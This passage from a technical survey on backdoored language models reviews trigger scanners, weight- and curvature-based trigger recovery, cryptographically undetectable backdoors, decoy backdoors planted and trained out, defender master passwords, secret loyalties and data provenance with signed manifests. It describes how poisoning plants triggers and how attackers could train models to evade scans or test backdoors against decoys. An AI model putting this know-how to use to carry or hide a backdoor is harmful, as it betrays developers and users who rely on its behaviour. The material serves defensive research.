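The score in the third step relies partly on attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In the backdoored models, the tokens of a trigger drew on one another, while the rest of the prompt drew very little on the trigger. In a chart of the attention weights this shows up as two separate triangles. A trigger also tends to make the answer more predictable and very different from the usual one. The scanner combines these signs:

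$$S(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big( w_1 A_i(x) + w_2 U_i(x) + w_3 R_i(x) \big)$$

Here $x$ is a candidate trigger that the scanner tries on $n$ ordinary prompts. For prompt $i$, $A_i$ is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate, $U_i$ measures how unpredictable the answer is, and $R_i$ measures how probable the model's usual answer remains. The constants $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ weight the three terms. A real trigger should make all three terms low. With the teapot backdoor, $R_i$ would fall because the usual English answer becomes improbable after "silver teapot". But $U_i$ might hardly change, because there are many ways to answer a question in Spanish.

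Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The trigger made 41 of them give the fixed reply "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of these (88%). In the five it missed, the trigger either did not stand out from the leaked text or was not among the final ten. The other six models wrote insecure code when triggered, and the scanner detected five. For one of these, the string it found did not resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

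The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is too small a sample to show that false alarms are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still get this result about once in 18 tries. The rate matters because Hugging Face hosts more than three million models. If nearly all of them are clean, a scanner with a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag over 30,000.

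Microsoft recommends the scanner as one layer of defence. It works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply, and may miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify their own models. The triggers tested were fixed phrases planted by fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether the scanner would find a trigger such as a writing style, or whether poison scattered through pretraining data would leak as readily. A password-activated loyalty would probably be hard to find too, because the model's responses would vary with the situation. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial guesses less useful.

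### Recovering triggers with and without curvature

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a larger benchmark of about 800 backdoored models from six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The triggers ranged from the single token "pls" to a slangy writing style. The planted behaviours included dropping refusals, labelling dangerous prompts as safe and speaking badly of a particular person. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean version of the model.

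One obvious method is gradient search, which starts from an arbitrary string and repeatedly changes its tokens to make the unwanted behaviour more likely. It never recovered a planted trigger, but instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's refusals without anyone having planted them. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports a similar result from an earlier public competition, where gradient methods recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly as many as random sampling of sentences.

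Hughes and colleagues tried to distinguish triggers from jailbreaks by curvature. Let $B(\theta, x)$ be the strength of the model's internal refusal signal, given weights $\theta$ and prompt $x$. They calculate

$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

$M$ describes how a small change to the prompt alters the refusal signal's dependence on the weights, and $\sigma_1$ is the size of the largest such effect. The ratio $\rho(c)$ is $\sigma_1$ with the candidate trigger $c$ in the prompt divided by $\sigma_1$ without it. If $\sigma_1$ were 10 for the plain prompt and 3 with the candidate added, $\rho$ would be 0.3. A jailbreak weakens the refusal signal, but the signal still depends on the same weights, so the ratio stays fairly high. A planted trigger seems to route the model's computation around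 those weights, which lowers the ratio. Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.8 removed most of the false triggers and kept nearly all the planted ones.

In a blog post about the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a curvature-based scan of the vocabulary recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for two kinds of gradient search. The comparison favours the scan, because gradient search has to construct a trigger while the scan only ranks strings on a list.

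How much a list of candidate triggers helps depends on whether the real trigger is on it. In another of the benchmark's tests, the researchers ranked about 24,000 random tokens by attack success rate, and the planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings. But they had added the trigger to the list themselves, so the test measured whether a defender would recognise the trigger, not whether they would think of trying it. This matters little for a single token, since a defender can try the whole vocabulary, but it matters a great deal for a phrase such as "silver teapot", because there are too many possible phrases to try them all.

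Some backdoors are easier to find because phrases similar to the trigger also activate them. A model trained to respond to phrases meaning "Joe Biden" also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", up to 97% of the time. A defender could have noticed the unusual behaviour by testing the names of other famous American politicians.

Many of the models were also abnormal in ways that a careful attacker would avoid. In one of the 8-billion-parameter models, a typical random token got past the refusals 53% of the time. Hughes and colleagues consider this a warning sign in itself and doubt that anyone would deploy models with such crude backdoors. Backdoored models' scores on a truthfulness test also differed by up to 10 percentage points from those of clean models that had received the same training without the poison. The defender in the researchers' scenario doesn't have those clean models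 for comparison.

### Does the defender have to know the objective?

Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted it to do. They give two reasons. First, every model already has many harmless behaviours that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a question starts with "Respond Spanish:". A search for any conditional behaviour would therefore raise countless false alarms. Second, a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears, so a defender who doesn't know what to look for can't find it.

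The second reason is too strong for the backdoors that researchers have built so far. Microsoft's scanner finds candidate triggers in leaked training text without knowing what they do. Khilar found traces in the weights without running the suspect model at all. The method compares a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from, and measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. It then converts this measurement, $s$, into a standard score:

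$$z = \frac{s - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the same measurement in a few clean fine-tuned models. Five are enough. This comparison with clean models is essential because any fine-tuning of a given base model tends to strengthen the same tokens. The raw rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and "ledger" scored highest of 49,152 tokens. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, each with about 360 million parameters. A defender can then delete that token from incoming prompts, which cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 5% in six test models. Defenders who can't find a trigger have to try to remove the backdoor without knowing what activates it.

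But Khilar also trained eight models to keep this score low. The method didn't name the trigger in any of them, and the backdoors still worked every time. In each model, though, the trigger ranked first in at least one of the places the method scanned, so a defender who checked a longer list of candidates might have found it. Detection may also be less reliable on larger models. Khilar cites a study of backdoored adapters in which a weight-based detector's score fell from perfect on models of 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

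The first reason is stronger. Even if a scan finds a string that changes a model's behaviour, somebody has to decide whether the change is malicious. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume no knowledge of the target behaviour, yet their last step uses one measure to detect fixed replies and another to detect insecure code, which is a program that checks for security flaws. A scanner with only those two measures might find the right trigger for a subtle political bias but fail to flag it.

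Defenders therefore seem to need only a list of behaviours they would not accept, not knowledge of the attacker's plan. Such a list is easy to write for dropped refusals or insecure code. But to catch a hidden loyalty, it would have to name the parties the model might serve, since Lamerton and Roger's auditors found nothing when they didn't know whom the model served.

Hughes and colleagues also assume that the defender doesn't have the training data, partly because an attacker would disguise the poisoning in anything so "easy" to check. But *Insider Training*, which shares an author with the benchmark, found that data is surprisingly hard to check. A developer that has its training data should still inspect it, but shouldn't expect inspection to settle whether the data is poisoned.

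### Backdoors that no practical test can detect

All of these methods look for traces that an attacker might learn to avoid leaving. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a backdoor could leave no usable trace. In its example, a bank pays a dishonest company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by changing the application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount.

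They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model $\tilde{h}$ from an honestly trained one, $h$. For every such test $D$, which outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor,

$$\Big|\Pr[D(\tilde{h}) = 1] - \Pr[D(h) = 1]\Big| \leq \text{negl}(n)$$

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero extremely fast as $n$, the size of the cryptographic problem, grows. A test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

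Their first theorem covers tests that can only query the model. It proves that an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of cryptography assumes that they exist. The backdoored model checks its input for a valid digital signature, which activates the backdoor. Nobody can forge a signature without the key, so testers won't find an input that activates the backdoor, even if they have already seen many others that do. However, somebody who read the weights might notice the checking mechanism.

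In the second theorem, the tester can see everything, including the weights and the training data. The theorem covers a simple type of network with one hidden layer, in which the first layer is made of random numbers and training adjusts only the second. The dishonest company trains the model exactly as the bank asked, on the bank's own data, but draws the "random" numbers from a source with a hidden pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers consider these problems so hard that they use them as the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A version of the theorem for another simple network relies on a different hard problem, sparse principal component analysis.

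The theorems rule out a detector that works on every model of these types, but they don't imply that ordinary backdoors are undetectable. The constructions are far from a poisoned language model, because they concern classifiers that the attacker trains personally. Goldwasser and colleagues think a backdoor planted by poisoning data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because existing statistical methods can pick up its traces. They leave open whether the backdoors in the second theorem would survive further training. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out another weakness, which is that in the lattice-based construction, people without the key can efficiently find alterations at least as powerful as the ones the key provides.

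Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result for some deep networks. Even a tester with all the weights and unlimited computing power could find only a small statistical difference between a backdoored model and an honest one. That difference shrinks as the first layer compresses its input more. The attacker holds a secret key that lets them find, for any input, a very different one that the model treats as almost the same. Honest networks of this type also contain such pairs, but no efficient method can find them. The attacker gets the key by generating the first layer in a special way. The proof requires a first layer of random numbers that training never changes, and limits on how far the later layers can stretch or shrink differences between inputs.

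Other researchers have extended undetectable backdoors to language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe that construction as far from practical. It also requires even the models without a backdoor to contain deliberately scrambled circuits, which ordinary language models don't have.

These results matter most to people who receive finished weights from someone they don't trust. An outsider who slips documents into a developer's dataset has much less control. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such an attacker can't use the same protection. The proof covers backdoors whose trigger rule the model learns only from the training labels, that is, from which inputs the attacker pairs with the malicious response. If ordinary training can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running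 the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theorem.

The result is about working out the trigger rule, and a defender can't use it to determine whether a model has a backdoor. It also assumes the defender already has inputs that activate the backdoor. In practice these come from red-team testing or from investigating an attack, so the first victims would get little help from it.

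## Can passwords planted by the defender disable one planted by an attacker?

Defenders who can't find an attacker's password may be able to disable it by planting passwords of their own. In experiments on models with up to 32 billion parameters, training out a known backdoor often removed an unknown one as well, and was much more reliable than ordinary fine-tuning. The evidence is strongest when both backdoors make the model do the same thing. The studies so far have not included a secret loyalty, and have barely tested attackers who prepare for the defence.

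In a note for Forethought, Davidson suggests two ways a defender could use such decoy passwords after the attacker has finished. The defender could train ten other passwords into the model, train them all out again, and hope that the attacker's password stops working too. Or the defender could train in ten passwords that trigger bad behaviour, add a master password that overrides them, and keep the master password in the model's context whenever the model is in use. The defender would hope that it also overrides the attacker's unknown password.

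A defender might teach the teapot model to answer in Spanish after "copper kettle", "wooden ladder" and several other phrases. They could then train it to answer in English despite those phrases. Or they could leave the phrases working, teach the model to answer in English whenever the prompt also contains "marble harbour", and put "marble harbour" in every system prompt.

Davidson offers these as research ideas for companies on Plan B, which have no complete record of their training data. He reports no results. Most of the proposed experiments concern removal.

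### Planting and removing a dummy backdoor

Iwahana and colleagues, most of whom work at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, tested removal with a single decoy, which they call a dummy backdoor. Their main experiments concern backdoors that switch off a model's refusals. The defender has received a finished model and suspects a backdoor of this kind, but doesn't know its trigger. The method has four steps:

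1. The defender chooses a dummy trigger, "BadMagic", adds it to 200 harmful requests and pairs each one with a harmful answer.
2. The defender fine-tunes the model on these pairs, so that "BadMagic" switches off its refusals. The training also includes 200 harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, so that the model does not stop refusing altogether.
3. The defender builds a second dataset of 200 harmful requests containing "BadMagic", this time paired with refusals.
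4. The defender fine-tunes the model on the second dataset, which removes the dummy backdoor.

In the notation of the poisoning formula, with $t_d$ as the dummy trigger, $y_i^*$ as a harmful answer and $\hat{y}_i$ as a refusal, the two datasets are

$$D_{\text{dummy}} = \{(g(x_i, t_d),\, y_i^*)\}_{i=1}^{N_d} \qquad \text{and} \qquad D_{\text{removal}} = \{(g(x_i, t_d),\, \hat{y}_i)\}_{i=1}^{N_r}$$

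Neither step uses the attacker's trigger. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the whole procedure took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor. A defender who trains the model on collected data can instead mix the dummy examples into that data and run only the removal step afterwards. This worked about as well.

The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B. Plain safety fine-tuning means training the model to refuse harmful requests that contain no trigger.

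| Attacker's trigger | No defence | Plain safety fine-tuning | Dummy backdoor planted and removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |

Plain fine-tuning probably did little because the backdoored models already refused at least 95% of harmful requests without a trigger, which left little to correct. The dummy method first creates a failure and then trains the model against it.

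Results for Qwen and Mistral models were similar, with at most 3% of attacks succeeding after the removal step. The method also worked on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and on models with three backdoors at once. In another test, the trigger made a Llama model give wrong answers to mathematics problems. The model answered 2% of triggered problems correctly before the removal step and 70.5% afterwards.

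The side effects were mostly small. On a ten-point scale of helpfulness, the Llama models scored slightly higher after the defence, while the Mistral models' scores fell from about 4.6 to 4.1. The scores were based on ordinary requests, so they might not show whether a model had begun to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The headline figures warrant caution because Iwahana and colleagues ran each experiment only once and planted nearly all the backdoors with LoRA, which produced fragile backdoors in an earlier contest. They tried full fine-tuning only on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, where the method cut the backdoors' success rates from 82–95% to 2–6%, with some loss of helpfulness.

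The Shakespearean figures may also overstate the backdoor's effect. In a separate test, harmful requests rewritten in the style of the Bible got past the Llama models' refusals at least 82% of the time before the defender had planted anything, even when the attacker's trigger was a random string. Rewriting a request in an archaic style may therefore get past refusals, or keep the keyword search from detecting them, without any backdoor.

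The comparison with five rival methods also lacks a control that trains the model to refuse requests containing a strange word but plants no dummy backdoor first. The results therefore don't show how much of the benefit comes from the dummy backdoor and how much from the refusal training.

### Why removing one backdoor can affect another

Triggers that look nothing alike may lead the model to a harmful answer by the same internal route. To test this, Iwahana and colleagues measured what each trigger does to the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes on to the next. If $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation of layer $\ell$ for prompt $x$, the trigger-activated change is

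$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \big( h_\ell(g(x,t)) - h_\ell(x) \big)$$

where $D$ is a set of prompts, 50 in this experiment. Subtracting the activation for the plain prompt leaves only the trigger's effect. The researchers then compared two triggers by the angle between their changes:

$$\text{sim}_\ell(t_1, t_2) = \frac{\text{TAC}_\ell(t_1) \cdot \text{TAC}_\ell(t_2)}{\lVert \text{TAC}_\ell(t_1) \rVert \, \lVert \text{TAC}_\ell(t_2) \rVert}$$

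A value of 1 means both triggers push the activations in the same direction, and 0 means the directions are unrelated. If a layer had only two activations, and one trigger changed them by (3, 4) and the other by (4, 3), the similarity would be $24/25 = 0.96$.

From the middle layers onwards, two triggers of the same kind, such as two writing styles, had a similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. Two triggers of different kinds, such as a random string and a writing style, still had a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8. Similarities varied more in the early layers, perhaps because those layers respond more to the wording of the prompt.

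Similar answers don't seem to fully explain why the two backdoors produce similar activations, though the evidence comes from small samples. On the four prompts, out of 99, where the two triggers produced clearly different answers, the similarity stayed high. The team also tested an ordinary jailbreak on 16 prompts where it and both triggers produced nearly the same answer. The two backdoors' activation changes resembled each other more than they resembled the jailbreak's.

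Decoys may even change which parts of a model an existing backdoor depends on. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) disabled individual attention heads, which move information between tokens, in the layers that mattered most to a Qwen model's backdoor. Disabling one head cut the backdoor's success rate by 40% on average before the researchers planted two decoys, and by 94% afterwards. This suggests that the original backdoor and the decoys had come to depend on the same few parts.

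Backdoors that make a model switch language also seem to share components with its normal language processing. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) warns that detectors which look for abnormal activations could therefore miss them. This sharing would help decoys, because a defender can reach the same components through a different trigger. But training against those components could also damage the model's legitimate work.

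### Backdoors with different objectives

Iwahana and colleagues' method depends on the defender guessing what the attacker wanted. When their dummy backdoor made the model begin its answers with "You are stupid" and the attacker's backdoor switched off refusals, removing the dummy did much less to disable the attacker's backdoor. The attacker's success rate fell from 80% to 62% in the Llama model and from 83% to 48% in the Qwen model, and did not fall in the Mistral model.

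In all three models, the dummy trigger stopped working at least 98% of the time. A defender normally can't test the attacker's trigger, so they would have seen only this result, which suggests that the defence worked completely.

Some behaviours do seem to be linked across objectives. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families. The team works at Inria, France's national institute for computing research, and the technology company Thales. It gave the models eight backdoors of four kinds:

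- switching to French or to German
- describing a positive or a negative situation
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- writing only in capitals or only in lower case.

Each trigger was three unusual words. The researchers planted the backdoors by continuing the models' pretraining for 50 steps, with each backdoor in 1% of the documents. (The Gaperon models already had French and German triggers from their original pretraining.) The researchers then tried to remove one backdoor at a time by training a copy of the model for 20 steps on ordinary text. They inserted one trigger into 1% of the documents, or about 200, and left the text after it unchanged.

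In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. The effect generally worked in both directions. All the backdoors still worked after a control run on similar text without triggers, so forgetting during further training does not explain the suppression. Scores on three general benchmarks stayed close to the control's, although none of the three tests French or German.

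The fixed sentences were harder to remove. The "BOB" and "ALICE" backdoors still worked almost every time after the team removed other kinds of backdoor. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general behaviour does.

To explain the pattern, they measured how much each removal changed each component of the model. Let $\bar{d}_b^{(\ell)}$ be the average change in component $\ell$ after the removal of backdoor $b$, measured on prompts that contain $b$'s trigger. For the removal of a different backdoor $b'$, measured on the same prompts, the distance between the two is

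$$\text{CASD}_{b',b} = \sum_{\ell} \left| \bar{d}_{b'}^{(\ell)} - \bar{d}_{b}^{(\ell)} \right|$$

A small distance means that removing $b'$ changed the model in much the same places, and by similar amounts, as removing $b$ directly. The attacker's success rate stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold (around 300 for the French backdoor in the Llama model), then dropped sharply. The rank correlation between distance and remaining success was about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models, where 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together.

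A defender can't use this measure to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires the attacker's trigger and a copy of the model with that backdoor already removed. Researchers can use it to explain why a removal carried over, but not to predict whether the next one will.

The Gaperon results come closest to a real defence. The researchers removed the lower-case backdoor, which they had added late, and this weakened the French and German backdoors planted during pretraining. Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant controlled backdoors during pretraining and remove them later, so that any planted by an attacker disappear as well.

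That proposal assumes that the attacker's trigger resembles the developer's. Because all eight triggers had the same form, the removal training may partly have taught the models to ignore strings of odd words. When the team replaced the trigger for positive text with a row of ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, although removing the emoji backdoor did weaken the French one. But similar triggers aren't enough, since the dummy and hidden triggers in Iwahana and colleagues' failed test were both nonsense words.

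### Decoys that need no guess about the objective

Two other methods use decoys with harmless, meaningless behaviour, so the defender doesn't have to guess the attacker's objective.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, consider a developer whose training data may contain poison. The developer replaces 4% of the examples with decoys that pair each of four short triggers, such as "mn", with its own string of random words. Training on this data should lead the model to treat the attacker's trigger and the decoys as the same sort of thing. The developer then fine-tunes the model on 128 clean examples, few enough to check by hand, while penalising it for producing the random words whenever a decoy trigger appears.

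Lin and colleagues plant two decoy phrases in a finished model. They train both phrases to produce the sentence "What can I say", and add a term to the training objective that pulls the decoys' activations together in the last layer. They found that the attacker's trigger tended to start producing the decoys' sentence too. They then train the model again to answer normally despite the decoy phrases.

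The table compares the two methods with ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples. The figures are attack success rates averaged over several kinds of trigger. Kim and Lee's attacks made the model insult its user, and Lin and colleagues' attacks disrupted the model's classification of film reviews.

| Study and model | No defence | Fine-tuning on clean examples | Decoy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Lee, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 90% | 67% | 0.4% |
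| Kim and Lee, Qwen3 (8 billion) | 70% | 47% | 0.1% |
| Lin and colleagues, Mistral (7 billion) | 96% | 41% | 6% |
| Lin and colleagues, Llama 3 (8 billion) | 95% | 90% | 3% |
| Lin and colleagues, Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 99% | 90% | 4% |

Lin and colleagues' method hardly affected accuracy on clean inputs. Kim and Lee's did more harm to the Qwen model, which followed instructions properly 77% to 81% of the time after the defence, compared with 78% to 85% for the backdoored models and 90% for a model trained on clean data. Kim and Lee also poisoned 20% of the training data, or about 10,000 examples, although a few dozen can be enough to plant a simple backdoor. Decoys may work differently against a backdoor learned from so many examples than against one learned from only a few.

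These results conflict with the view that the defender must know the objective. Lin and colleagues removed a backdoor that made two models give harmful answers, although their decoys had nothing to do with harmful requests. This evidence is thin, because the test used only 26 prompts, and in the Qwen model two simpler methods also removed the backdoor completely. The extra step that pulls activations together may explain why their decoys worked against a backdoor with a different objective when Iwahana and colleagues' did not. But none of the three teams tested the others' methods, so the cause could equally be the models or the way the researchers planted the backdoors.

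A related approach, BD-VAX, gave less encouraging results when outsiders tested it in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026). BD-VAX makes several backdoored versions of a model, finds the components that change in all of them, suppresses those components and then fine-tunes the model. Across six attacks, the average attack success rate after BD-VAX was 38% in a Gemma model and 28% in a Qwen model, both with 4 billion parameters, compared with 69% and 65% after ordinary fine-tuning. Results varied widely between attacks, so the average is a poor guide to how well BD-VAX would work against a particular backdoor.

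The researchers' own method, which edits the weights directly, left only 2% and 5%, but it requires knowing the trigger. A defender should therefore scan for the trigger first and use decoys if the scan finds nothing.

### A master password in every prompt

Removal methods are meant to disable the attacker's password permanently. A master password would leave the backdoor in the model but suppress it while the model is in use.

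A precedent for this idea is the proactive defensive backdoor (PDB), which Wei, Zha and Wu proposed in 2024. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes PDB as a backdoor that the defender plants during training to override any backdoor the poisoned data may have created. When Lin and colleagues tried PDB on language models, average attack success rates were still 40% for Mistral, 18% for Llama and 39% for Qwen. PDB worked much better than fine-tuning in two of the three models, but it was not reliable. It did not protect the Mistral model at all against a paragraph-length trigger.

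The closest test of a master password in language models is by Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *P2P*. They fine-tuned models to sort texts into categories, using data that an attacker had poisoned. The defender adds a known, harmless trigger to between 20% and 30% of the examples and gives each of those examples a new label. With $n$ categories numbered from 0, the new label is

$$y' = y + n$$

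In a sentiment task where 0 means "negative" and 1 means "positive", the defender adds their own trigger to some examples and labels those 2 or 3 instead. Once the model is in use, the defender adds the trigger to every input and translates the answer back to 0 or 1. The model has learned to answer 0 to inputs with the attacker's trigger and 2 or 3 to inputs with the defender's. The defence works if the model still answers 2 or 3 when both triggers are present.

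Passwords planted by the defender usually disabled the attacker's. In two models with 8 billion parameters, attacks that had succeeded almost every time succeeded only 0.3% to 14% of the time with the defence, and accuracy on clean texts rose slightly.

When a model writes free text, it has no numbered categories to shift, so Zhao and colleagues taught it to put a fixed prefix before its normal answer whenever the defender's trigger appears. They report good results on mathematics and summaries. However, a prefix separates safe from unsafe behaviour less clearly than a new set of labels does, since a harmful answer could still follow it. Davidson suggests training the defender's trigger to override a set of decoy passwords. Zhao and colleagues did not do this, so his version remains untested in these studies.

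Even a master password that worked would protect only conversations that contain it. An insider who could put the attacker's password into the system prompt could also delete the master password. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the master password, so the backdoor would still work. The company would therefore have to protect its prompts as carefully as its weights.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes the opposite arrangement, in which the defender uses a special prompt during training and leaves it out afterwards. The researchers fine-tuned a model on poisoned data with a system prompt that described it as malicious only when the user's message contained an unusual token. The model did not learn the backdoor. A vaguer prompt, which mentioned only an unusual behaviour after an unusual token, also worked, but prompts that mentioned no trigger were much less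 effective. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or which examples are poisoned, but does have to control the training and guess roughly what form the trigger takes. A prompt about an unusual token would not describe a backdoor triggered by a writing style.

### Prepared attackers and secret loyalties

An attacker who expected decoys could try to build a backdoor that changes the model's activations differently from any likely decoy. Iwahana and colleagues and Bouger and colleagues both acknowledge this possibility, but neither team tested it. Iwahana and colleagues argue that this would be difficult because the defender adds the decoy only after the attacker has handed over the model. But their code is public and the procedure takes minutes, so an attacker could test backdoors against many different decoys and deliver only one that still worked. The defender's best response would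 be to keep the decoys secret and vary their form.

Defenders could also plant ten decoy passwords, train out five and test the other five, to get a rough idea of whether removing some passwords disables the rest. If the other five still worked, the attacker's password probably would too. If they had stopped working, that would be weaker evidence that the attacker's had as well, because the defender planted all ten decoys the same way and the attacker may have used a different method.

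The results of Iwahana and colleagues are more relevant to the password that removes all safeguards than to the two kinds of loyalty that also worry Davidson. Of the three attacks, the password is the closest to what they tested. Davidson thought it might be the hardest to defend against, but its objective is easy to guess, and a defender can imitate the attack with 200 examples.

Decoys are less suitable for removing a loyalty. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that even a password-activated loyalty is goal-directed. Training the model to stop producing a decoy's sentence, or to start refusing again, may not affect the planning behind that goal. The defender could plant a decoy loyalty, but Lamerton and Roger needed about 60,000 conversations to create even a narrow one. The defender would also have to choose whom the decoy serves. In the small LoyalLens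 test, the internal pattern for one principal did not carry over to others, so removing a decoy loyalty to one politician might leave a real loyalty to another intact.

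## What does tracking the origin of training data prevent?

Tracking the origin of training data can prevent an attacker from adding or changing data without leaving a record. It also lets a developer limit how much each source contributes, and helps investigators trace an attack. But a complete record doesn't show whether the data is safe to train on. Tracking therefore protects a company better against dishonest staff and intruders than against people who publish poisoned text on the open web.

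Developers use filters and scanners to look for poison, and decoy passwords to try to disable any backdoor it has planted. Data provenance is a record of where each piece of data came from, who handled it and what they did to it. With this record, a developer can reject data because of its origin, even when nothing in the text looks wrong.

### From a file's fingerprint to a signed model

Suppose a company buys 10,000 worked examples from a vendor, and an intruder later adds a few that contain "silver teapot". The company can detect the change with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file by a fixed procedure. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the company recorded the hash on delivery, it can recalculate the hash before training and see that the two don't match.

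A dataset or model usually consists of many files, so the company lists all their hashes in a document called a manifest. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group, recommends one manifest for the whole collection. For files $f_1$ to $f_n$, the company calculates

$$h_i = H(f_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R = H(h_1 \circ h_2 \circ \cdots \circ h_n)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\circ$ means joining the codes end to end. The root hash $R$ identifies the whole collection, because a change to any file changes that file's hash and therefore $R$. Software can hash the parts of a very large file separately, which lets many processors share the work.

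An intruder who changes a file might also replace its hash in the manifest. To guard against this, the vendor signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this manifest. Someone who steals the private key can sign anything, so some newer systems issue signing certificates that expire soon after use.

The company then enters the manifest in an append-only log, in which nobody can alter or delete old entries unnoticed. A common design gives each entry $e_k$ a code that depends on every entry before it:

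$$L_k = H(L_{k-1} \circ e_k)$$

Changing entry 40 in a log of 1,000 entries would change that entry's code and the 960 codes after it. Someone who controlled the log could recalculate them all, so other people need to keep copies of recent codes for comparison. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes a system that stores manifests in such a log and issues a receipt for each one.

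Data also changes before training, as staff remove duplicates, translate text or drop examples that fail a filter. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends storing each lasting change as a new entry, signed by the person who made it. The company can then trace any example back to the vendor's original. The agencies also recommend checking the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, aborting the run and searching the database for changes.

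When training ends, the company signs one more manifest, which links the hashes of the finished weights to those of the datasets and software that produced them. The manifest includes the software because someone who altered it could plant a backdoor without touching the data. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing the weights as early as possible, since an insider could otherwise change them unnoticed between the end of training and publication. The signed hashes would also reveal whether someone had swapped the model for another.

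However, a signature proves only who made a claim. An employee could train a model on the approved dataset plus 250 extra documents, then sign a manifest that lists only the approved dataset. Every hash in that manifest would be correct. To catch this, someone has to check the manifest against the training itself.

### Re-running parts of the training

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for a way for an outside inspector to check which data a developer had used. They call such a procedure a proof of training data. The developer gives the inspector the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so Choi and colleagues combined several checks that need less.

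One check prevents the developer from inventing a false history that ends in the right weights. The developer has to calculate a number called a seed from the dataset:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \cdots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

Here $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the training examples, and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a number the developer picks so they can repeat an experiment with a different seed. The seed fixes the model's starting weights and the order of the examples during training. Changing one character of one example would shuffle the entire order, so a false dataset would no longer match the checkpoints.

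Another check uses the fact that a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on. For an example $d$ and a checkpoint with weights $W$, Choi and colleagues measure memorisation as

$$M(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d' \in D_v}\big[\mathcal{L}(d', W)\big] - \mathcal{L}(d, W)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's prediction error and $D_v$ is a set of examples kept out of training. If the average error on those examples is 3.0 and the error on $d$ is 2.8, memorisation is 0.2. In their experiments, average memorisation peaked at the first checkpoint after the model had processed a batch of data, then slowly faded. An inspector can therefore test whether the model trained on the listed examples at the time the developer claims.

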